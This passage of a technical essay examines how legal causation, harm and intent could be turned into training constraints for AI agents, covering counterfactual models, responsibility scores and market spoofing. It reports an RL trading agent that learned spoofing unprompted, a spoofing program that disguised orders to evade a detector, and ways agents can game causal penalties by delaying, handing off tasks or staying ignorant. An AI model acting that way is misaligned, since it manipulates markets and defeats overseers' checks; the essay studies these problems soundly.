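Even so, the formulas for road junctions leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and assume that the driver has a clear view. They also simplify causation, a concept that matters far beyond traffic. A driver who enters a junction must not endanger others, which includes causing them to brake. Under the formula, a car "causes" another to brake if it is less than 15 metres in front and the other slows by at least 1 m/s². The car in front therefore counts as the cause even if the driver behind brakes for a dog.

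## How can causal responsibility be made a constraint?

Legal tests of causation usually start by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, a comparison the junction formula leaves out. For example, a driver who brakes for a dog would have braked even if the road ahead had otherwise been empty.

### What courts ask

The main test of causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law is the but-for test, under which a defendant's act is a cause of the harm if the victim would not have suffered it without the act. In the earlier GDPR example, the late notification is a but-for cause of the customer's fraud loss if timely notification would have prevented the loss.

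Causal responsibility can be hard to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the case of a sailor who drowns after someone has destroyed the ship's life preserver. A court has to guess whether anybody would have thrown it far enough and in time.

The but-for test can also leave no one responsible for a harm. Suppose two people start separate fires, each large enough to burn down a house, and the fires merge. Neither fire is a but-for cause, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway, yet courts hold both people liable. The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") counts an act as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm and would not have been sufficient without the act. Each fire qualifies because it could have destroyed the house without the other.

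In other cases, applying the but-for test would hold too many people responsible. If a railway negligently delays a train, and a flood hits the train much later and further down the line, the damage would not have happened but for the delay. Courts treat this as a coincidence and do not hold the railway liable. They also do not impose liability for very remote consequences, unless the defendant intended them, or for some harms that a later person brings about. The later person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is voluntary, independent and seriously wrongful. A fraudster's act meets these conditions, so the company could argue that the fraud, rather than the delay, caused the customer's loss.

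People are usually not liable for failing to prevent harm unless they had a duty to prevent it. Even when two people had a duty, if either failure alone was enough to produce the harm, courts mostly hold neither liable. These rules matter for Article 33 because a late notification is a failure to act.

### A model of what would have happened

Researchers use a structural causal model to answer but-for questions. Some of its variables, called exogenous, represent chance and background conditions and take their values from outside the model. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables. A program can work out what a different act would have led to by keeping the exogenous values as they were, setting the act to its new value and solving the remaining equations again.

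Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares the versions of their definition. All of them have three conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. A different act would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at fixed values.
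3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

The versions differ over which values the second condition allows the other variables to take. The 2005 version permits values that never occurred, as when we suppose the other person had not acted, but the outcome must still follow from the original act when any of these changes are made. The 2015 version allows only the values the variables actually had.

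Halpern illustrates the difference with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Her throw is not a cause under the but-for test, because the bottle would have broken without it. Under the 2015 definition, the program can hold "Billy's rock hits the bottle" at its actual value, false. The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw is a cause. Holding variables at their actual values does not make Billy's throw a cause.

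### One late notice and two late agents

Suppose software agent A must supply the facts for a notice, and agent B must supply the legal assessment. The notice is late if either agent is late, and in this case both are. Let A, B and L equal 1 if agent A, agent B and the notice, respectively, are late, and 0 otherwise. Then L = max(A, B), with A = B = L = 1.

- If A alone had been on time, L = max(0, 1) = 1. The same holds for B, so the but-for test blames neither agent.
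- The 2005 definition may suppose that B was on time. L then depends entirely on A, so A's delay is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's.
- The 2015 definition has to leave B at 1, so A's delay alone is not a cause. Changing both gives L = 0, which makes the two delays together the cause and each delay a part of it.

The NESS test would count each delay as a cause, since each was sufficient. The predominant rule for failures to act would hold neither owner liable if the agents had different owners. If one company runs both agents, both delays are the company's own, and the division between the agents matters only for training.

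A training penalty has to be a number, and Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* provides one. It defines an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. For agent A, only B's delay would have to change, so A's responsibility is 1/2, and so is B's. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five votes would have to change before the result depended on any single vote, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

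These results depend on which variables the designer includes. Halpern shows this with a forest fire example that has the same structure as the late notice. In the two-agent case, the designer adds a variable for "only B was late" and sets L = 1 if A was late or only B was late. The notice is still late in the same circumstances as before. But both agents were late, so "only B was late" is false, and if the program holds that variable at false, L depends on A alone. Agent A's delay is now the sole cause, and B's delay is not part of any cause. Halpern regards this as a feature, because adding the variable signals that we care whether the fire, or here the lateness, came about through A. In a legal dispute, whoever writes the model could use this to shift the blame.

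### Why transition probabilities are not enough

The transition probabilities of an MDP do not determine what would have happened in a particular run if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that several causal models can fit the same MDP but give different answers to that question.

Suppose harm follows with probability 0.5 whichever of two actions the agent takes, and the chance variable U is a fair coin.

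| U | Model 1, action taken | Model 1, other action | Model 2, action taken | Model 2, other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Harm | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| Tails | No harm | No harm | No harm | Harm |

If the agent acts and harm follows, the coin must have landed heads. The other action would still have led to harm in model 1 but would have avoided it in model 2. Even a million test runs could not show which model is correct, because each action leads to harm half the time in both.

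The probabilities do set limits, provided they come from experiments or from data without hidden common causes. Let p be the risk of harm under the action taken and q the risk under the alternative. If harm occurred, the probability that the alternative would have avoided it lies between

max(0, 1 − q/p) and min(1, (1 − q)/p).

When p and q are both 0.5, the range runs from 0 to 100 percent. If 30 percent of customers suffer fraud after a late notification and 10 percent after a timely one, the range is 67 to 100 percent. Whenever acting in time would cut the risk by more than half, the delay was more likely than not a but-for cause of a given loss, whichever causal model is right.

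### The Gumbel-max assumption

To get a single answer, Oberst and Sontag assume a particular mechanism for chance:

1. The model draws a random number gⱼ from a Gumbel distribution for each possible next state j. The environment moves to the state with the highest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is that state's probability.
2. After seeing which state occurred, a program keeps only draws that would have produced it.
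3. It replaces the probabilities with those for the other action, keeps the same draws and finds the new highest value.

The mechanism can reproduce any set of transition probabilities. It also guarantees "counterfactual stability", which means that another action would have led to a different outcome only if it makes that outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. This rules out some strange answers. For example, if the other action makes a state less likely and leaves the probability of the observed state unchanged, the answer cannot be that it would have led to the less likely state.

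For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the assumption always gives the lowest value in the range, which is 67 percent in the fraud example and zero in the coin example. It therefore favours whoever acted. Suppose the incident agent can restore a server from one of two backups, each corrupted with probability 0.5, independently of the other. It picks the first, which is corrupted. The second had a 0.5 chance of working, but under the Gumbel-max model it would have failed too. A designer can fix this case by including the condition of each backup in the model, so that less is left to unexplained chance. Where nobody knows what determines the outcome, the assumption remains a guess, and Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish it from the alternatives.

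They used it to find cases for doctors to review, which is less demanding than assigning liability. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, trained a treatment policy on the records and asked what would have happened to each patient under that policy. In about 10 percent of the cases, the model predicted that a patient who died would probably have lived. But the trained policy was worse than the original one. The records left out glucose levels and diabetes, so the policy had learned to stop treating patients whose glucose was dangerously low. A causal model with a missing variable can therefore wrongly predict that an agent would have saved patients who would have died under its policy.

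### Several agents, many decisions

The standard definitions have further problems when agents react to each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies models in which several agents act and each sees only part of the state. In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote into a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink the bodyguard leaves untreated. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies.

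The 2015 definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause because the victim survives if the program holds the assassin's action fixed and moves the antidote to the wine. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

Triantafyllou and colleagues instead look for a smallest set of actions that would have had to change to prevent the outcome. An action in this set counts as a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run as in the real one. The other actions in the set are background conditions. In the example, changing the assassin's action alone is enough, so the bodyguard's action is not in the set.

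Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two, using 50 lost or drawn games for each of five deck sizes. In games where the two players under study made 12 choices in total, the 2015 definition wrongly labelled at least two choices as parts of causes in half the games, and the but-for test wrongly labelled at least three. Correcting such errors changed the players' combined responsibility scores by 50 to 112 percent in the worst cases, depending on how the scores were calculated. "Wrongly" here means contrary to the researchers' own principles, so the experiment shows how often the definitions disagree, but not which is right in law.

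Even a simple five-round draw had 19 combinations of causes and background conditions. The program found them by exhaustive search, with access to every player's policy and the outcome of every chance event. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising branches. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the effect an action has through agents' later actions from the effect it has through the environment. A designer could use this to handle intervening acts, by discounting harm that passed through somebody else's deliberate choice. The law's other conditions, such as serious fault, would still need their own labels.

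For agents built on language models, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys methods that remove or replace one step of a recorded run and rerun the rest. The change in the result measures the step's contribution. But a rerun usually involves new chance events. In the coin example, rerunning with the other action would produce harm half the time, which reveals nothing about the original toss.

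### Harm compared with what?

A causal penalty also needs a definition of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares a person's actual situation with the one they would have been in if the agent had taken a default action. Harm is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, and cases where they would have been worse off count separately as benefit.

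Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. The default is no treatment.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive only because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |

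An agent that only counts survivors is indifferent between the two treatments, but most doctors would choose treatment 1. The 10 percent figure assumes that treatment 2 is as likely to kill patients who would have survived untreated as those who would have died. Survival rates alone are consistent with any figure from 0 to 20 percent.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level, where "causes" follows the 2015 definition, applied to the act compared with an alternative. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so simply comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the bombing shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues say that the drone did harm them,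 for the same reason that Suzy's throw counts as a cause of the bottle breaking.

Richens and colleagues offer a more complex version of their measure for such cases. They object that the rival definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for all but simple models. It could not handle their main application, drug dosing, because a dose can take any value. Beckers and colleagues reply in effect that a measure of harm first needs a sound account of causation. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends their yes-or-no definition to amounts of harm.

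Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies because a hospital's software missed a tumour that a human would probably have found. The family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis. The hospital argues that the software is more accurate overall and that the comparison should be with outcomes possible under its policy. Neither side derives its baseline from the causal model. Beckers and colleagues treat the dispute as a disagreement about the default and think a definition should make that disagreement visible. Where a legal duty exists, it settles much of the question of which default to use. For the customer of the company that missed the deadline, the natural default action is notification within 72 hours.

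### Adding the causal term

Richens and colleagues subtract harm from the agent's objective:

V = U − λh,

where U is the user's utility, h is the harm and λ sets how much the agent should avoid causing it. With λ = 1 and a utility of 1 for survival, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Using data on the drug aripiprazole, they found that a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the improvement in symptoms by only 2 percent. A designer could instead cap expected harm, as in a constrained MDP, or have a shield block actions whose expected harm is too high.

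After each training run, a program would infer which chance events fit the run, replace the agent's action with the default and simulate what follows. The agent's penalty is λ times the amount by which the simulated outcome is better than the actual one. Oberst and Sontag drew five alternative runs for each recorded one, which gives an idea of the extra computation.

An automaton cannot calculate this charge from a trace. In the coin example, both causal models produce the same trace, an action followed by harm, but require opposite charges. Once the designer has chosen a causal model, a program could calculate the charges in advance and attach them to the automaton's transitions, but those charges would be correct only while the environment stays the same.

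Suppose λ = 2. Half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so a fixed penalty of 1 for each death after treatment 2 has the same effect as the causal calculation. If the disease becomes deadlier and kills 90 percent of untreated patients, only one in ten deaths after treatment 2 counts as a harm, and the correct penalty falls to 0.2. With the old penalty, the agent scores treatment 1 at 0.64 and treatment 2 at 0.60, so it chooses treatment 1, and 16 more patients in every 100 die than under treatment 2. With the correct penalty, treatment 2 scores 0.76 and treatment 1 still scores 0.64, so the agent chooses treatment 2.

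Richens and colleagues study single decisions where the objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They prove that, for any such objective, under mild conditions, the environment can change in a way that makes the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains. Penalties attached to violation specifications are objectives of this type. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely. It also doesn't matter for a rule like the 72-hour deadline, which a company can break without harming anyone.

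### Ways to avoid being a cause

An agent penalized for causing harm can reduce its penalty by making itself less of a cause. In the example of the two late agents, suppose a late notice carries a penalty of 20 and each agent loses 5 in other reward by finishing on time. Agent A expects B to be late.

| How the penalty works | A's loss if late | A's loss if on time |
|---|---|---|
| Only but-for causes pay | 0 | 5 |
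| Each agent pays 20 times its degree of responsibility | 10 | 5 |
| Each agent pays 20 for missing its own deadline | 20 | 5 |

Under the but-for rule, each agent does best by being late if it expects the other to be late. Using degrees of responsibility solves this problem for two agents but not for five. If all five are late, each has a responsibility of 1/5 and is penalized 4, which is less than it would lose by being on time. Penalizing every agent for its own missed deadline avoids diluting the penalty and needs no causal model. It also resembles how courts treat the two fires, where each person is liable although neither fire was necessary for the damage.

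Triantafyllou and colleagues found another loophole, through which an agent could halve its penalty by becoming more determined to do harm. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a drink and does so at the first. If the assassin would not have tried again after missing the first chance, their degree of responsibility is 1. If they would have used the second chance, it falls to 1/2, because two actions would have had to change. Triantafyllou and colleagues close the loophole by no longer letting an agent's own background actions reduce its responsibility.

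A more ordinary way to avoid responsibility is to hand the task to somebody else. Suppose the incident agent can pass a notification to a contractor's agent that is late one time in five. If any later actor breaks the causal chain, the incident agent faces no penalty for passing it on. Courts are stricter, since mere negligence by the later actor does not break the chain. A but-for penalty of 20 would also apply to a late notification after a handover if the incident agent would have been on time itself, but the expected penalty is only 0.2 × 20 = 4. The agent still does better by handing over unless the penalty exceeds 25. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies the general problem of how agents should choose strategies when they know how responsibility will be assigned.

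Whether an agent is penalized for doing nothing depends on the default action it is compared with. If the default is silence, an agent that never notifies anyone causes no harm by definition. If the default is timely notification, staying silent can count as harm. If the fraud rate is 30 percent after late notice and 10 percent after timely notice, and silence is assumed to be as risky as late notice, the agent would be held responsible for harming between 20 and 30 percent of customers, depending on the causal model.

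With a suitable baseline, a causal penalty can make an agent less passive than an ordinary penalty would. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages Alice's investment. A risk-averse assistant may cancel the investment because it counts every possible loss as one it caused. A harm-averse assistant that measures harm against leaving the investment alone never reduces her expected return.

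Responsibility also doesn't depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility given the agent's beliefs before it acted. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Blame suits a constraint that has to work before the outcome is known. However, an agent can lower its blame by staying ignorant, since an incident agent that never investigates may see little chance that its silence will hurt anyone. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may depend on what someone should have known. Using that standard would remove the advantage of not investigating, but the designer would have to specify what a careful agent would have found out.

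## How can intent be made a constraint?

Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, blame depends on what an agent believed before it acted. Some legal rules also depend on what the agent was trying to achieve. Neither a trace nor a structural causal model records that goal. A causal model can show that an act raised a price, but not that the agent acted in order to raise it.

### Four grades of fault

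The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template many US states have adapted, distinguishes four grades of fault. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) compares the code with English law and draws on both to define intent for software. The incident agent might, for example, wipe a server holding logs the company must preserve.

| Grade | Test | Example | What a prosecutor must show |
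|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | The agent wipes the server to get rid of the logs | An aim |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | It wipes the server to remove malware, aware that the logs will go too | A belief |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | It sees a 30 percent chance that the server holds the only copy, and wipes it anyway | A belief about the risk, and a gross departure from lawful conduct |
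| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | It never checks what the server holds | The risk, and a gross departure from reasonable care |

Of purpose, knowledge and recklessness, only purpose requires a claim about the agent's aims. For the other two, a designer can have a shield block actions whose estimated risk is too high, though no single limit suits every harm. Ashton points out that a 0.5 percent chance of breaking a window is not the same as a 0.5 percent chance of killing someone. Small risks also add up, so an agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 0.1 percent risk of causing a harm, has a 63 percent chance of causing it at least once.

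Limiting the probability of harm does not stop an agent from intending harm. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. People also intend the means they choose to reach a goal. In 1960 an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his aim was to expose corruption.

Side effects that a person foresees but does not want are harder to classify. In the standard example, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the plan, but under the Model Penal Code the bomber causes them knowingly. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder. If the bomb works only one time in ten, death is not practically certain when the bomber plants it. Ashton's definition covers this case because it also counts side effects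 that would be almost certain if the plan succeeded.

### Spoofing

An exchange's order book lists the current offers to buy and sell. A trader who wants to sell can place large bids just below the market price, so that demand looks strong. Other traders raise their own bids. The trader then sells at the higher price and cancels the large bids before anyone accepts them.

Section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the US Commodity Exchange Act, which Congress added through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, prohibits spoofing in futures and other derivatives markets. The act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the act, filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one that settled for $920 million.

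Placing an order and cancelling it are both lawful. An honest trader might bid, see the price fall and cancel, leaving the same trace as a spoofer. A specification that treated every cancellation as a violation would therefore prohibit ordinary trading. A designer cannot use a limit on risk instead, because under CFTC guidance reckless trading does not count as spoofing.

"Intent to cancel" also concerns a later act, and Ashton calls intent of this kind "ulterior intent". Under his definition, an agent has ulterior intent if it is committed to a certain action in a particular foreseeable situation, and would intend the result at that point. An agent with a fixed policy is committed in advance to everything it would do. If an honest trader's policy is to cancel bids whenever the price falls, the trader has ulterior intent to cancel every bid it places. The definition separates honest traders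 from spoofers only if the designer adds a test of why the agent bids.

### Would the agent still have done it?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer such a test. Roughly, an agent acts in order to influence something if it would not have acted had the act been unable to influence it. The calculation needs the agent's beliefs, its utility function and a "reference set" of alternatives:

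1. Compute the expected utility of the act.
2. Compute the expected utility of each alternative, but hold the outcome in question at the value the act would have given it.
3. If an alternative is now at least as good as the act, the agent acted to influence that outcome. If the agent had several reasons, hold several outcomes at once, but no more than necessary.

In an invented example, a spoofer has contracts to sell. Its bid raises the price in 60 percent of cases, which earns it an extra 10. In 5 percent of cases, somebody accepts the bid before the spoofer can cancel, which costs it 20. The bid is therefore worth 6 − 1 = 5, and placing no bid is worth 0. If the price behaved as though the spoofer had bid, placing no bid would be worth 6, which is more than bidding is worth, so the spoofer bids to influence the price. If instead only the executions happened as though it had bid, placing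 no bid would be worth −1, which is less than bidding is worth, so buying is not its reason for bidding.

An honest buyer gains 50 from acquiring a large number of contracts. Its purchases push the price up in 70 percent of cases, which costs it 10, so buying is worth 43 on average. If the price rose just as often without the purchases, not buying would be worth −7, so the buyer would still buy. If it got the contracts anyway, not buying would be worth 50, so it would not buy. The buyer therefore acts to acquire the contracts, and it foresees the higher price without intending it.

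This test identifies the purpose of the bid, whereas the statute refers to an intent to cancel. The test comes closer to the statute if the reference set is changed to bidding and leaving the bid in place. Relative to that alternative, the purpose of the spoofer's plan to cancel is to prevent execution. An honest trader may also cancel to prevent execution, but it places the bid in the hope of buying.

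The results depend on which variables the designer includes in the model, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. In their example, someone diverts a runaway trolley towards a man whose body will stop it before it hits five other people. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends his death.

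Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define the intended value of an outcome as the best one the agent considers possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object with the example of an app that earns its reward when a user keeps watching. The best case for the app is a user who falls asleep with it switched on, so under the earlier definition the app intends only that case, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead count an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent's choice affected the outcome and the outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting.

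The two definitions can therefore disagree about a spoofing run. If good news would have raised the price anyway, the spoofer did not intentionally cause the rise under Ward and colleagues' definition, but it still bid in order to influence the price under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. The latter is closer to the statute here, because a prosecutor does not have to prove that the price moved.

### Measuring intent from a policy

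Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, do without a utility function. They compare the agent's policy π with the policies that are most and least likely to bring about an outcome. Their "intention quotient" is

ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min),

where each P is the probability of reaching the outcome from the present state. The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much the agent's choices matter. Over a whole trace, the states where they matter more receive more weight. In the experiment, an average scope of at least 0.5 and a quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intentional behaviour, while a quotient of 0.25 or less counted as evidence against it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates the measure with the outcome written as a formula over labels, which would fit the specifications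 in a restraining bolt.

Suppose the least effective trading policy never raises the price and the most effective one raises it 80 percent of the time. The table also includes a second spoofer, which places small bids to avoid attention but still profits from them.

| Trader | Chance of raising the price | Intention quotient | Acts to influence the price, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test? |
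|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofer with large bids | 0.6 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Spoofer with small bids | 0.3 | 0.375 | Yes |
| Honest large buyer | 0.7 | 0.875 | No |

The honest buyer has the highest quotient, and the cautious spoofer's quotient is inconclusive. The quotient measures how strongly a policy promotes an outcome, regardless of why the agent chose that policy.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing, on a slippery road with a parked truck blocking the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so this run alone was weak evidence. The program then generated similar collisions with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour. Across 21 scenarios in total, the quotient was 0.86 and the scope 0.52, which counted as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. A second car had a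 quotient of 0.14 after 26 scenarios. A third still had a quotient of 0.53 after 100, so the method reached no conclusion about it.

A car that drives fast and ignores pedestrians could score as high as one that tries to hit them, so the measure does not distinguish recklessness from purpose. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intent, partly because the method does not examine the agent's beliefs.

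### Foreseen but not wanted

Ward and colleagues use an example to show how the definitions apply to side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

| Definition | Did Bob intend to destroy the car? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | No | He would have lit the fire even if it could not affect the car |
| Ward and colleagues | No | A guarantee that the car would burn anyway would not have stopped him |
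| Ashton, direct intent | Yes, read literally | Not lighting the fire would have made the loss less likely |
| Ashton, oblique intent | Yes | The loss was almost certain |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | Strong evidence that he did | If only the fire can destroy the car, the quotient is 1 |

Under the Model Penal Code, Bob destroyed the car knowingly but not purposely. The first two definitions therefore suit offences that require purpose, and oblique intent suits those that require knowledge. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds oblique intent to counterfactual definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

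Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, could foresee causing it and aimed at it, but the aim can be "implicit", which requires only that some alternative was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this on the ground that courts also infer aims from conduct, for instance when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. Taken literally, the definition would also mean that every driver directly intends every foreseeable collision, because staying at home would have been safer. Ashton accepts that inferring an aim from conduct needs care.

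### Changing the world to find the purpose

Designers know the reward they gave an agent, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses only behaviour, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course.

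A company could test a trading agent in a simulated market where the price will rise whether or not the agent bids. A spoofer would then have no reason to bid, but an honest buyer still would.

Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition if the agent adapts optimally to every change and switches policy only for a strict gain. Many trained policies do not adapt that well. If nothing in an agent's observations shows that the price will rise anyway, it will keep placing its spoofing bids, and the test will wrongly indicate that it did not intend to raise the price. The company could retrain the agent in the altered market, but it would then be testing a different policy.

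### Training an agent not to spoof

Byrd used a detector trained on examples. He simulated a stock market with 1,010 traders, ten of which predicted short-term price movements from the order book. He added a hand-written spoofer and ran 1,160 market days with different settings, including 200 days on which the spoofer traded honestly. Spoofing was profitable, mainly at the expense of the ten order-book traders.

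The simulation produced about 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, of which 84,666, or 3.2 percent, came from the spoofer. Byrd trained neural networks to recognise the spoofer's sequences. The same purchases, bids and cancellations may or may not amount to spoofing, depending on which comes first.

Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with a reinforcement learning agent that received its trading profits, less a small charge for each request to the exchange. It discovered spoofing by itself, although its list of actions already included the necessary steps, such as bidding slightly below the market price and refreshing the bid. To discourage this, Byrd used the detector's score Θ, between 0 and 1, in two ways:

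- Reward shaping multiplies the profit from a sale by 1 − Θ.
- Action reranking multiplies the estimated value of each possible action by 1 − Θ before the agent chooses.

Byrd reports that the agent stayed profitable and avoided spoofing that would have earned it more. But reward shaping only reduces the reward for spoofing, which may not be enough to prevent it. Suppose an honest sale earns 10 and a spoofed one 15. A spoofing score of 0.9 reduces the spoofed profit to 1.5, but a score of 0.3 reduces it only to 10.5, in which case the agent would still spoof.

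The printed formula for reranking also fails when estimated values are negative, because multiplying by 1 − Θ then raises the value of a suspicious action. Suppose spoofing has a value of −2 and a score Θ of 0.9, and the only alternative has a value of −1 and a score of 0. Under Byrd's rule for choosing actions, the formula raises the chance of spoofing from 27 to 69 percent. Subtracting a penalty instead would avoid this.

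Byrd knew which sequences were spoofing because he had written the spoofer, so he could label their intent. The detector recognises only a pattern of behaviour. An agent that loses reward when the detector reacts has an incentive to find a form of manipulation that the detector was not trained on. Byrd describes earlier work in which a spoofing program learned to disguise its orders as ordinary market making.

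### Removing the reason to spoof

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that needs no examples of spoofing. The designer marks part of the environment as "delicate", meaning that a good reward for it is hard to write and an agent can easily manipulate it. One of the paper's examples is the market price of an asset. During training, the program scores each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part behaved as it would have under a default action, so the agent gains nothing by influencing that part.

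The values below come from applying the method to the invented traders, with "no order" as the default. The last row gives the honest buyer a second option, buying in small lots. This costs 2 in delay but reduces the expected cost of the higher price from 7 to 1.

| Action | Actual value | Value with the price as if there were no order |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing bid | 5 | −1 |
| No order | 0 | 0 |
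| Honest purchase, all at once | 43 | 50 |
| Honest purchase, in small lots | 47 | 48 |

The spoofer stops bidding, because its bids now carry only the risk of being executed. But the honest buyer now buys everything at once, because it also ignores how a higher price hurts it. The method removes both the incentive to raise the price and the incentive to avoid raising it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent may still affect the delicate part as a side effect, and that the method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm.

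Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. A path-specific objective cuts this path, so under their definition the agent cannot intend to move the price, though it may still know that the price will move. For an offence that requires only knowledge, the designer would also need a penalty or a shield.

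The calculation also depends on a causal model. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone cannot determine these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. A designer could compute the effects in a simulator like Byrd's, but the results would be only as accurate as the simulated traders' behavior. The designer also has to mark every forbidden route. The CFTC's guidance lists other purposes of spoofing, such as overloading a quotation system or delaying other people's trades. An agent could still pursue these if the price were the only variable treated as delicate.

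### Can a trained policy intend anything?

A common objection is that intent in law is a state of mind, and a trained policy has no mind. Some agents, such as those trained by Q-learning, may predict an action's reward but not its results, so it is hard to say what they foresaw. The objection is especially serious for spoofing because a bid is spoofing only if it is made with intent to cancel, whereas the maker of an agent that kills someone without intent may still be liable for negligence. Byrd accepts that inadvertent spoofing by a learning agent may not be a violation under the present rules.

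Ashton replies that the law already attributes intent to companies, and that animals such as crows make tools for later use. On this view, an agent has intent if it pursues an aim and uses a model of its actions' results to choose among them. The comparison with companies is weak because people with minds of their own run them, as Ashton concedes. Attributing intent by function can also be too broad. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural test may ascribe intent to any system that adapts. A thermostat would pass, because it switches off the heating when something else warms the room. They consider the test more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

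Lawmakers could instead use an objective standard, which compares the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable trader or algorithm. This would avoid any claim about minds, but it would change the offence, which currently requires more than recklessness.

Courts could also look to the intent of the people who built or deployed the agent. If a company trains an agent to spoof, the agent is its tool. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate, the Singapore Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. It could do so because the program was deterministic and he had set the price. A company that asks an agent only to maximise profit may not know that the agent has learned to spoof. The company is also hard to treat as an accessory, because accessory liability usually requires that someone else committed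 a crime, and software cannot commit one. O'Keefe and colleagues propose legal duties that apply directly to AI agents, which might close this gap.

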